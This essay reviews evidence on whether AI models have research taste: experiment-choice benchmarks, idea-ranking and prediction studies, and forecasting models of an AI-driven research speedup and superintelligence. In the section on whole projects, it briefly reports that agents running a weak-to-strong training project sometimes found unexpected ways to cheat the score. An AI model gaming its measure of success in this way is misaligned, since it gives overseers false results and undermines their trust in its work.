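Anthropic argues that AI could speed up research even without good taste. Whether AI lacks taste depends on what it has to choose. AI companies have so far left the largest choices to people. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a METR risk assessment that found no evidence that any of four leading companies relied on agents to set research agendas or budgets. The choice of individual experiments is easier to hand over to AI, and researchers have measured AI's taste most carefully on such choices.

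### Choosing experiments on a fixed problem

Jaffe and Sherburn built TasteVal to measure experimental taste separately from coding ability. The model they are testing, the Researcher, only describes experiments. A second model, the Coder, carries them out. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, whichever model is the Researcher. Other AI models read the messages between the two, partly to stop the Researcher from leaving research decisions to the Coder.

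The eight tasks include choosing training data, adapting existing models and making models resist harmful prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep them secret so that no model can learn the answers, but they published another task that they didn't use. In it, the Researcher picks 500 million tokens (words or parts of words) from about 5 billion tokens of raw web text to train a small model that should predict text equally well in nine languages. The raw text has almost 1.5 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu, so the Researcher has to decide how often to repeat the scarce languages and which pages to leave out.

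Each run can use one advanced AI chip for up to 40 hours. The Researcher sees its submissions' scores on one dataset, but the final result depends on a second, hidden dataset.

Twenty-four experts did the same tasks with the same Coder and limits. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the subject first. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline.

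The compute multiplier compares how long the expert's run and the model's run took to reach the weaker run's final score. If the expert took all 40 hours to reach that score and the model reached it after 20, the multiplier is 2. If the model took all 40 hours to reach a score that the expert had reached after 10, the multiplier is 0.25. Jaffe and Sherburn combine results with a geometric mean, so these two would average √(2 × 0.25), or about 0.71.

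Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, had a multiplier of 2.3, meaning that it needed less than half as much experimental compute as the best expert to get equally good results. The 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because there are only eight tasks and the multipliers often differ greatly between them. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert's run including pay. Claude Fable 5.1 had a multiplier of 1.68 on the seven tasks it did not refuse, but its interval included 1, so it may be no better than the experts.

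The leading models' multiplier has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then. Their final scores relative to the experts' scores have doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no similar acceleration.

These two trends can both be right, because a small lead in score becomes a large lead in hours when progress slows down during a run. Suppose an expert gets half of the final score in the first hour, then gains the same amount each time the hours double. A model that always scores 10 per cent higher would match the expert's final score in about 20 hours instead of 40, a multiplier of 2. A model that always scores 10 per cent lower would have a multiplier of about 0.5. The first model's score is only 22 per cent higher than the second's, but its multiplier is about four times as large. The multiplier is therefore a good measure of how much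 computing time better choices save, which is why some forecasts of AI progress use it, but it exaggerates the difference in results. It also describes only one chip working for a long time, and a laboratory running thousands of experiments at once might save more or less.

The models didn't achieve these results by inventing anything. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI model label 540 final submissions according to whether they tuned a known method, combined several, modified one or included an invention. None included an invention, and neither did any of about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The experts' submissions included no inventions either. Of these, 20 per cent tuned a known method, 72 per cent combined several and 8 per cent modified one. Forty hours on one chip may be too little time for an invention to improve the results.

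The experts were better at distinguishing real improvements from noise. The strongest ones began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. This weakness is important because many published gains in the field shrink when somebody retests them. More thinking may help here. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and its reasons for stopping an experiment early. It became about 1.4 times as efficient, though that gain could be due to chance.

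Real research problems seldom come with a score. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore hid the scoring rule and the validation data on four of the tasks, and told the models only that a score existed. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With so few tasks, these falls could be due to chance. The experts had also worked with the scoring rule, so the lower figures understate how well the models would compare with people who didn't have it. Without the rule, the models had to choose their own measure of success. Opus 5.0 often built a test from public data that resembled the hidden data it expected. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, which often predicted the hidden score poorly.

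### Next steps and whole projects

Anthropic compared models' research decisions with those of its own researchers. It found 129 moments in early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the tested model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Opus 4.5's idea in 51 per cent of the comparisons and Claude Mythos Preview's in 64 per cent.

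This test favours the models, because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's next move was strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If the judge prefers Mythos Preview's suggestions 64 per cent of the time when researchers choose badly and 20 per cent of the time when they choose well, the model would do better overall only if researchers chose badly more than about two-thirds of the time. For now, such a model is probably more useful as a second opinion than as a replacement for the researcher's judgement.

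Anthropic also let agents run a whole AI safety project, which was to find a way for a weak model to train a stronger one. Each method was scored by how much of the gap it closed between the weak model's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Anthropic reports that two researchers spent seven days improving four methods from earlier work and closed 23 per cent of the gap. Agents then worked for another five days and closed 97 per cent, at a cost of about $18,000.

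The agents worked a total of 800 hours, far more than two people can work in a week, so the result doesn't show that their individual choices were better. When experiments take little time and effort and the score is clear, many ordinary choices can replace a few excellent ones. People had also chosen the problem and the score, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. The agents sometimes found unexpected ways to cheat. Anthropic concludes that the main difficulty is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing measures that agents can improve without cheating. Designing such a measure also takes taste, because it determines which results the agents will pursue.

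In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave agents research questions from three recent AI papers, with no score and no access to the papers' findings or the internet. Teams of six agents rediscovered 62.7 per cent of the findings on average, compared with 14 to 21 per cent for other agent systems with the same experiment time. The teams had to commit to a direction for a minimum period and regularly consider whether human researchers would find it worthwhile. On one of the three questions, removing both requirements lowered the share of findings they rediscovered from 75.8 to 57.9 per cent.

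The agents did worst, at 41.9 per cent, on the question that gave them the most freedom. They also spent a lot of effort on directions that researchers considered dull or unpromising. The scoring method doesn't count good findings that weren't in the original paper, so it may underrate the agents. But people had still chosen the question and prepared the experimental set-up.

### Predicting results before running an experiment

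A researcher who could predict results accurately would need far fewer experiments. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI could do this, using pairs of competing methods from published AI papers. The model read descriptions of both methods and predicted which had won on more of the paper's benchmarks. GPT-4.1 was right about 52 per cent of the time. After it was trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and given a program that searched the literature, it was right on 77 per cent of 1,585 new pairs.

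The untrained model did somewhat better than its score suggests. This team (not the Wen and colleagues who retested optimisers) asked about each pair twice, swapping the order of the ideas, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the better idea both times. A model that guessed at random each time would be counted correct on only a quarter of the pairs.

The team then compared the trained system with human experts on 45 harder pairs. Five experts judged each pair, and their majority vote was right on 22 (48.9 per cent), no better than chance, even though the pairs were in their own areas. The system was right on 29 (64.4 per cent). Luck could explain much of the difference. The experts also spent only about nine minutes on each judgement and had much less practice at this task than the system, which was trained on thousands of pairs.

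Under the bell-curve assumptions used earlier, an accuracy of 64.4 per cent corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44, and 77 per cent to about 0.75. For picking one idea from 100, the lower accuracy would be worth as much as testing four or five ideas at random and keeping the best, and the higher accuracy as much as testing about 20. The lower figure is probably the better guide to new work, because papers leave out many ideas that failed, and Wen and colleagues found an accuracy of only 63.6 per cent on 35 unpublished ideas.

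Jaffe and Sherburn asked newer models to predict an experiment's score, which is harder than predicting just the winner. The models read a description of the experiment and the results of earlier ones in the same run. The error was the difference between the predicted and actual scores, divided by the typical change from one experiment to the next. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.21, because identical experiments don't always get the same score. The best models have closed about half of the gap between the two figures, and on the current trend they would close 90 per cent of it by late 2030.

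No experts made the same forecasts, so it is unclear whether the models are better or worse than people. The models' error has fallen fairly steadily, by about 0.05 a year, so better prediction is unlikely to be the whole reason the compute multiplier began to rise so quickly.

### Judging and ranking proposals

Many proposals don't lead to a result that a computer can score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers rated them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their ratings. Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, hardly more than chance.

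Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs that a researcher had rated with strong confidence after discussion and whose ratings were at least two points apart. For the 92 remaining pairs, they estimate that other researchers would agree 77 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 per cent of the time, and most other models, including Opus 5, did no better than chance. Each model's margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers could be much smaller than 17 points.

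Some of the models' errors came from focusing on how well each proposal answered its question, although the instructions told both people and models not to. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions, which implies that it agreed on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs in which they answered the same one. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. Thinking for longer also helped Fable 5, whose agreement with the researchers rose from 48 per cent at the lowest setting to 60 per cent at the highest.

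Kanke tested whether agents can choose among their own ideas, and had every idea carried out to see what the agents had missed. Six models, including GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5, read seven recent papers about language models. For each paper, each model proposed five small experiments as a single researcher and five as a team. The models ranked each set of five and predicted whether each experiment would pass a threshold the models had set. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and AI judges assessed them.

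The judges considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. Only 73 of those went beyond the original paper in a way that few researchers would think of. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol proposed most of the less obvious experiments, while Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 more often proposed checks of the paper's claims or obvious next steps.

The agents were better at proposing experiments than at ranking them. The experiment an agent ranked first was the judges' favourite 38 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random pick. But picking the first experiment the agent wrote down worked about as well, and that tended to be an obvious one. The agents' predictions were better than a simple average of past results, but a fresh copy of the same model that read only the paper and the five proposals predicted just as well, so the agents' extra reading doesn't seem to have improved their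 predictions. There was no human comparison, and two of the three models that judged the value of the experiments were also among the six that proposed them.

### Coming up with ideas

Carrying out an idea can considerably change people's opinions of it. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea to carry out, from either a human expert or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling them which. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and could not change the main method. Other experts then scored the finished projects, also without knowing where the ideas came from. The table compares these scores with the scores reviewers gave the same ideas before anyone tried them.

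| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up with lower scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance. The study is therefore stronger evidence that reviewers overrated the AI ideas in advance than that those ideas were worse. It also tested only one model, which is now long out of date.

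*IdeaTaste*, from November 2026, covers newer models, though mostly small ones. Six models searched the literature up to the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computing. The developers compared the proposals with researchers' 2026 papers. They used the similarity of those papers to one another as the human level. The proposals reached 26 per cent of that level for the literature they cited and 18 per cent for their ideas. The proposals matched the researchers' choice of problem much more often than their choice of approach.

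The AI proposals that resembled no 2026 paper don't seem to have been good ideas that others had overlooked. Eleven reviewers rated 192 proposals and papers for expected success on a scale of 0 to 100, without being told which were which. The papers averaged 71, the AI proposals 50, and the AI proposals that resembled no 2026 paper 47. The comparison somewhat favours the papers, because they describe ideas that people had already carried out and published. Reviewers also correctly guessed that a proposal came from AI 86 per cent of the time, which may have affected their ratings. Matching more human ideas didn't guarantee higher ratings, since Llama 4 Scout matched the most but was rated lowest.

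AI ideas may also be less varied than human ones. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) took 11,683 papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they gave nine models the titles and abstracts of a few earlier related studies and asked for a new idea. Between 47 and 64 per cent of the models' ideas were attempts to connect separate lines of research, compared with 12 per cent of the ideas in the actual papers. The task partly encourages this, since anyone given a few abstracts may try to combine them.

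But Kanke also found signs of repetition among stronger models. For one paper, all four of the larger models wrote down the same experiment first, whether they worked alone or in teams. If many laboratories rely on similar agents, they could try fewer approaches and have fewer alternatives when one fails.

### Agreement, citations and results

These tests compare an AI system's choices with what experts prefer, what a field later publishes or cites, or experimental results. A model can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

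Suppose experts' ratings of proposals have a correlation of 0.3 with how well the projects would turn out. A correlation that low is plausible, since Si and colleagues found that scores before and after execution were only weakly related in most cases. If ratings and outcomes both follow bell curves, a model that knew every outcome in advance would agree with the experts on only about 60 per cent of pairs. Fable 5 had the same level of agreement on TASTE. This result therefore doesn't show that researchers are better than Fable 5 at picking successful projects, though it is surely not a perfect judge.

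Citations and later publications measure what a field rewarded, which depends partly on its habits. For example, a model trained to match the literature on human genes would learn to prefer genes that researchers already study heavily.

Results are the best standard, so TasteVal and the prediction study by Wen and colleagues are more convincing than tests of agreement. But results can serve as a standard only when they arrive quickly and somebody knows how to score them. In 1954, Meselson and Stahl could not have learned from any score that DNA replication was a good problem to work on.

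### Training models to have taste

A model trained on any of these standards will probably acquire the kind of taste that standard measures. Training on experimental results has worked well for choosing between two published methods, as in the jump from 52 to 77 per cent described above. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on benchmark results can match or beat leading general models at comparing ideas. The developers haven't yet tested how much these models would help researchers draw up a shortlist.

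In fields without clear scores, publication records are another source of training data. In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) object to training on citations because citations take years to build up and depend partly on an author's connections and the journal's prestige. They trained small models to predict which of four tiers of journal had published an article from a short description of its question and theory, without its methods or results.

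In management research, their best model chose the right tier 59.2 per cent of the time. The majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members was right 41.6 per cent of the time, and leading general models averaged 31.1 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The best result in any of the eight fields was 85.5 per cent, in psychology.

This shows that publication records contain patterns that models can learn easily and that experts don't fully recognise. But a journal's tier is different from an idea's value, and the models may have learned what is fashionable in leading journals, or simply which topics each journal tends to publish. A funding agency that relied on such a model could push even more scientists towards the same popular questions.

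Training could also improve experimental taste. Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that AI companies may not yet be training for it directly, in which case the recent gains are a by-product of more general progress.

### Which choices AI can make at expert level

| Choice | AI compared with experts |
|---|---|
| Experiments on a fixed problem with a clear score | At least as good |
| The better of two published methods | Probably better, after special training |
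| The next step in a research session | Often better after a mistake, usually worse after a good move |
| The better of two safety proposals | Agrees with experts less than they agree with one another |
| New research ideas | Probably worse, but the tests used old or mostly small models |
| The best of its own proposed experiments | No comparison with experts |
| Which problem to work on | Not measured against results |

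AI now matches experts at some aspects of choosing experiments, at least when the problem is small and success is easy to measure, so claims that it lacks research taste altogether are out of date. The evidence for the lower rows is weaker and may soon be outdated, because only some of these tests included the best models of early October 2026.

AI systems' strategic taste, the skill of choosing a problem, has barely been tested. *IdeaTaste* shows that models can often find problems that researchers also choose, but it doesn't show whether those problems were worth choosing. To find out, researchers would have to let AI systems and experts choose problems independently, give both sets of projects the same resources, and compare how useful the results were. That could take years, and the models tested would be obsolete by the time the results were known.

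## How fast would AI progress be if coding were automated and judgement were not?

If AI companies automated coding completely while people still chose what to work on, the speedup in research would depend on whether extra experiments could make up for unchanged judgement, and on how much computing power those experiments took. No laboratory has reached that point, so estimates come from mathematical models in which several of the most important numbers are guesses.

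### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and Alex Kastner, treats coding and research taste separately. It divides the future of AI research into three stages. The first ends with an Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather dismiss all its software engineers than stop using AI to code. The second ends when AI matches the best human researcher's research taste. In the third, AI improves itself until either progress stalls or it reaches superintelligence, which means being much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks.

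The developers expect the first stage to end soon. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update: Uplift and Revenue* (2026) added a simpler way to estimate the date. Kokotajlo thinks AI makes engineers at the leading companies about twice as fast, that the gain over their normal speed doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponds to a speed-up of about 20 times. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

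Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, summarised the model's equations in a comment on the forum version of the original announcement, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The central one is:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Taste is the value a company gets from each experiment, and throughput is how much experimentation it does. Multiplying the two is much like multiplying a laboratory's hit rate by the number of experiments it runs.

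Throughput depends on coding labour and experimental compute. People and AI share the coding, which consists of many different tasks. Extra work on one task hardly makes up for too little on another, so the tasks that AI can't do hold back the rest. Suppose AI does half of the tasks at almost no cost and all the programmers move to the other half. Coding labour then rises about 2.8-fold, or about 32-fold if AI does 90 per cent of the tasks.

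Research effort then improves software efficiency, which is how much capability a company gets from a given amount of training compute:

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ (software efficiency)^β

The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. In Lifland's median case in December 2025 it was about 0.315, so each time efficiency doubles, a company needs 24 per cent more research effort to keep efficiency growing at the same rate.

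Effective compute, the model's measure of AI capability, is software efficiency multiplied by training compute. As effective compute grows, AI gets better at both coding and taste, which raises research effort again.

### Unlimited coding with the same taste

To see what automated coding could do on its own, we can hold taste fixed and look at how the model combines coding labour with experimental compute:

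throughput = (α × compute^ρ + (1 − α) × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The weight α measures how much compute matters relative to labour. The exponent ρ measures how easily one can replace the other, and a negative ρ means they are complements. The developers' median estimate of ρ is −0.155, which makes compute and labour mild complements.

Both inputs also have diminishing returns. The model takes the square root of the number of coders working in parallel, so ten times as many coders count as only about 3.2 times as much labour. It raises experimental compute to the power of 0.65, so ten times as much compute counts as about 4.5 times as much.

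If we set both inputs to 1 today, throughput is also 1. As coding labour grows without limit, the labour term shrinks towards zero because ρ is negative, and throughput approaches α^(1/ρ). The table shows this cap, and throughput on the way to it, for three combinations of α and ρ.

| Coding labour compared with today | Throughput if α = 0.7, ρ = −0.155 | Throughput if α = 0.5, ρ = −0.155 | Throughput if α = 0.7, ρ = −1 |
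|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 100 times | 1.8 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 times | 2.9 | 6.7 | 1.4 |
| 1 million times | 4.1 | 13 | 1.4 |
| Unlimited | 10 | 88 | 1.4 |

With the developers' median ρ, the cap is high, but approaching it would take an enormous amount of coding labour. If α is 0.7, even a million times as much coding labour makes experimentation only about 4 times as fast. Ten times as much compute would make it 2.7 times as fast, about the same speedup as from several thousand times as much coding labour. With a ρ of −1, adding coding labour soon stops helping.

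According to Kwa's summary, the developers' 90 per cent interval for the research speed-up from unlimited coding labour is 2 to 201 times. If ρ is −0.155, these limits correspond to α values of about 0.90 and 0.44 respectively. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives a figure of about 30 for a ρ of −0.2, close to the 32 that the formula gives with equal weights.

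Data can't yet narrow this range much. Whitfill and Wu's two main estimates of how easily labour replaces compute lie on either side of the model's value. One would mean there is no cap, and the other would mean extra coding labour adds nothing.

Even a tenfold increase in research effort gives only a temporary burst of progress if nothing else changes. Suppose software efficiency is tripling each year when coding labour becomes unlimited, and research effort jumps tenfold and stays there (α = 0.7, β = 0.315). Efficiency then rises about 115-fold in the first year, but only 6-fold in the second and 3-fold in the third, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. If research effort could rise only 1.4-fold, efficiency would rise 3.6-fold, 2.5-fold and 2-fold over the same three years, not much more than the 2.6-fold, 2.1-fold and 1.8-fold expected with no speed-up.

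The first-year figure of 115 is also too high in practice, because a company has to train new models to use better software, which takes time. The developers added this delay to their model in August 2026, which lowered the predicted probability of very fast progress.

But the formula may be too pessimistic about very large amounts of labour. Kwa doubts that it holds there, since a superhuman AI researcher might learn to run the same experiments with less compute. Lifland points out that a company with that much labour could move to research that needs fewer large experiments. Both changes would raise the cap, although deciding to make either is partly a matter of taste.

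### How better taste could sustain the acceleration

Taste has no such cap in the model's formula for research effort, because doubling taste doubles research effort at any level of throughput. The developers set the median researcher's taste at 1 and that of someone in the top 0.1 per cent at 3.7. They assume taste follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, so each standard deviation multiplies taste by about 1.5.

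These numbers are based on judgement and a survey of 12 people. Their spread is close to that of scientists' Q, but this is only weak evidence that the spread is right, because Q reflects much besides taste.

As effective compute grows, AI's taste moves up the same scale. To estimate how fast, the developers looked at how quickly AI had moved through the human range in other skills. AI replaces a company's researchers once its taste is better than theirs, and the company's overall taste is the average of the remaining researchers and the AI. The average therefore rises slowly while AI is replacing the weakest researchers, and faster once AI has better taste than nearly all the company's researchers.

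In a taste-only singularity, improvements in taste are enough to make progress faster and faster, without growth in computing power or further gains in coding. This requires m, the number of times taste doubles when effective compute doubles, to be greater than β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

Lifland's median value for m in December 2025 was about 0.248, below his β of 0.315. At these values, each doubling of software efficiency raises taste by 19 per cent but makes further progress 24 per cent harder, so the next doubling takes slightly longer. Taste doubles once for every four doublings of efficiency, and each doubling of taste takes about 20 per cent longer than the one before.

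The uncertainty around this median is large. In 38 per cent of simulations with Lifland's numbers, successive doublings got faster. In 17 per cent of simulations, each doubling took no more than about 0.7 times as long as the last, as in the developers' earlier and more aggressive model. If the first doubling takes a year, five doublings take 2.8 years when each takes 0.7 times as long as the last, and 7.4 years when each takes 20 per cent longer.

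Whether there is a taste-only singularity can depend on small changes to the guesses. In August 2026 Lifland raised two of his estimates after seeing early results from TasteVal. Halstead also took those results into account, while Kokotajlo left his higher estimates unchanged. The table shows what their numbers imply if β is 0.315 for all three. The taste slope measures how quickly AI's taste improves as AI becomes more capable.

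| Forecaster | Taste slope | Top researcher's taste | m | Time for each doubling of taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, before August | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 | 20% longer than the last |
| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 | 7% longer |
| Halstead, August | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 | 8% shorter |
| Kokotajlo, August | 3 | 4 | 0.38 | 11% shorter |

The comparison is rough because the forecasters may also disagree about β. A taste-only singularity occurs in about half of Kokotajlo's full simulations, which allow for uncertainty in every number.

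AI could still become superintelligent without one, because companies keep buying more computing power. With Lifland's December numbers, the median simulation took five years to get from an Automated Coder to superintelligence. Lifland's own median estimate was two years, partly because the model leaves out AI's effect on designing and making chips.

### Who sets the direction, and how far taste can go

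Kwa's first objection about taste is that the model averages it over the whole staff. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, three with a taste of 3.7 and the rest with a taste of 1. The average is 1.008, so in the model the three best researchers add less than 1 per cent to the company's research effort. But if those three decide what everyone else works on, the company's effective taste could be much closer to 3.7.

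Lifland accepted this criticism and replied that the team had meant to replace the average but had run out of time. A faithful version would have to track how much experimental compute each person and each AI controls. The model also leaves out the possibility that people and AI could choose better together than either would alone.

If a few leaders set a company's direction, the benefits of AI taste would probably be delayed, because an AI with ordinary taste can't improve on the leaders' choices, however many of their junior colleagues it replaces. Progress would speed up only once AI had better taste than the leaders, though it might then do so abruptly.

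Kwa also questioned whether the scale means anything beyond the human range. If a researcher three standard deviations above the median is 3.7 times as good as the median, an AI nine standard deviations above it would be about 50 times as good. Nobody knows whether ideas 50 times as good as a median researcher's exist.

Lifland replied that the model includes an upper limit on taste, so growth eventually falls below the exponential rate. The 12-person survey suggested that a standard deviation of taste makes about as much difference near the top of the human range as across the whole upper half. This supports using the scale for people, but it is little guide to an AI far beyond the human range, and Lifland warned against relying on such a small survey.

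### Taste may wear out

Another comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* argues that taste is a set of learned rules of thumb about which experiments will be informative, rather than a general ability that grows with effective compute. On this view, researchers can acquire taste only from the results of experiments, their own or other people's. As a field moves into new conditions, the old rules become less reliable, and researchers who don't keep learning eventually return to trial and error. Reading every textbook and interviewing every expert would improve an AI's taste once, but wouldn't keep it up to date.

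The history of AI gives some support to the idea that research taste doesn't always carry over to new settings. Tests on small models gave little sign of how valuable the Transformer would become in large ones, so a researcher whose intuitions came from small models could have misjudged it badly. The same problem may also partly explain the "pivot penalty", the drop in impact when scientists change topics.

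If the argument is right, a taste-only singularity would tend to undermine itself. Suppose a company runs 1,000 experiments while its software efficiency doubles, and its taste then doubles while it keeps running experiments at the same rate. Even allowing for ideas becoming harder to find, the next doubling of efficiency takes only about 620 experiments. The field changes as much as it did during the previous doubling, but the AI has fewer results from which to learn how the new conditions differ from the old. Its taste could keep up only if it learned more from each experiment.

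Unlike people, thousands of copies of an AI could share the lessons of every experiment at once. Some good habits, such as measuring random variation before trusting a result, should also remain useful however far the field moves. The comment leaves open how fast taste becomes outdated. Researchers could estimate this by testing whether an AI that chooses experiments well at one scale still does so at ten or a hundred times that scale, without any new results to learn from.

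### A model without taste

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress could keep speeding up through its own results, with no growth in human labour or computing power. Their model has no separate term for taste. Progress is a loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. The acceleration is self-sustaining if the product of three elasticities is greater than 1:

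- The return to research is how much algorithmic efficiency grows for each 1 per cent of growth in research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1.
- The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency is about 6.5. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, so a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points.
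- The response of research effort to capability is the one they can't measure directly.

The third number therefore has to be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.154, which means each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by at least about 15 per cent. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7.

Their rough estimate of the actual figure is about 9 per cent a point. It assumes that AI contributed nothing in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out and studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster, and that it produced a fourfold gain by Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. The fourfold figure comes from later reports by Anthropic's staff, and Cunningham and colleagues consider it very likely too high. A twofold gain would imply only about 4 per cent a point.

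This estimate is an average over the period, and the latest models may contribute more per point than earlier ones. The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that algorithmic efficiency, counting every stage of training, improves tenfold a year. With that figure, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 per cent, below their 9 per cent estimate. But research effort has probably grown faster since coding agents arrived, which would lower the return and raise the threshold. The calculation suggests that AI research was not yet accelerating by itself, but that conclusion remains uncertain.

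Cunningham and colleagues list AI's lack of taste as one reason human labour might remain a bottleneck, but they leave modelling taste to later work.

### What measured taste does to the forecasts

TasteVal can replace some of the guesses about taste with measurements. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the compute multiplier of leading models has doubled with every 4.6 ECI points since December 2025, compared with every 15.7 points before then. Under Kokotajlo's numbers in the AI Futures Model, taste doubles about every 8 points.

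When Jaffe and Sherburn ran 10,000 simulations with their figure and Kokotajlo's other numbers, the chance of a taste-only singularity rose from 51 to 88 per cent. The median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028, and the chance of reaching it before 2030 rose from 46 to 69 per cent. They call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts.

The biggest assumption is that AI gets better at choosing problems as quickly as it gets better at choosing experiments. TasteVal measures only experiment choice, and nobody has measured problem choice against results. Suppose the two matter equally, so that overall taste improves at the average of their rates. If problem choice improved half as fast as experiment choice, overall taste would double about every 6 ECI points. If problem choice didn't improve at all, overall taste would double every 9 points, which is slower than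 Kokotajlo assumed. One reason to expect problem choice to lag is that feedback on it takes much longer to arrive.

The extrapolation also requires the recent trend to continue and to apply to laboratories with thousands of chips, not just to tasks on one chip with a clear score. The trend's 95 per cent interval is 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, so even on TasteVal's own tasks, taste may be improving no faster than Kokotajlo assumed.

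It is also unclear how much a compute multiplier of 2 would speed up a laboratory's research. Jaffe and Sherburn treat it as a doubling of taste, which doubles research effort in the AI Futures Model. That is reasonable if getting each result in half the time doubles the pace of research. But they also describe it as equivalent to doubling the computing power available for experiments, which in the model raises throughput by only 57 per cent, even with unlimited coding labour. Under that interpretation, their trend is equivalent to a doubling of taste about every 7 ECI points, only slightly faster than Kokotajlo's 8.

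Jaffe and Sherburn also add taste to the model by Cunningham and colleagues. A doubling every 4.6 points means that each point makes experimental compute about 15 per cent more productive. Each point also makes AI researchers more productive, by a proportion called γ, which Cunningham and colleagues put between 0.15 and 0.3. With each gain weighted by its share of research spending, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration becomes:

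0.151 × share spent on experiments + γ × share spent on AI researchers > 0.154

If a company spends nothing on human researchers, this holds for almost any division of spending as long as γ is above about 0.21, as it is across most of its estimated range. The calculation also assumes that γ doesn't already include the benefits of better taste.

The result depends heavily on whether the laboratory still pays human researchers. Suppose a fully automated laboratory spends 60 per cent of its budget on experiments and 40 per cent on AI researchers, and γ is 0.2. Each ECI point then raises research effort by about 17 per cent, just above the threshold. If a third of the budget goes to human researchers and the rest is split the same way, the gain falls to about 11 per cent, well below the threshold. Jaffe and Sherburn find that, with a third of spending on people, the acceleration is self-sustaining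 only if γ is in the upper half of its range and experiments take no more than about 30 per cent of spending.

A third is a realistic share. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about that much of the cost of training AI models. Companies have since greatly increased their spending on computing power, so the share may now be smaller. But if a company still needs people to choose its problems because AI can't yet do it, the company will keep paying them.

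### Would progress compound with people in charge?

Anthropic argues that the acceleration of AI progress would compound even if AI never developed good taste. It reasons that people would spend most of their time setting directions, which is a single-digit percentage of the work, and Claude would do the rest.

Researchers' own time is one limit on how fast AI progress could be. By Amdahl's law, the part of a process that isn't sped up limits how fast the whole can go. If setting directions is 5 per cent of the work and AI does everything else instantly, research can become at most 20 times as fast. Anthropic acknowledges the general problem and gives its code-review bottleneck as an example.

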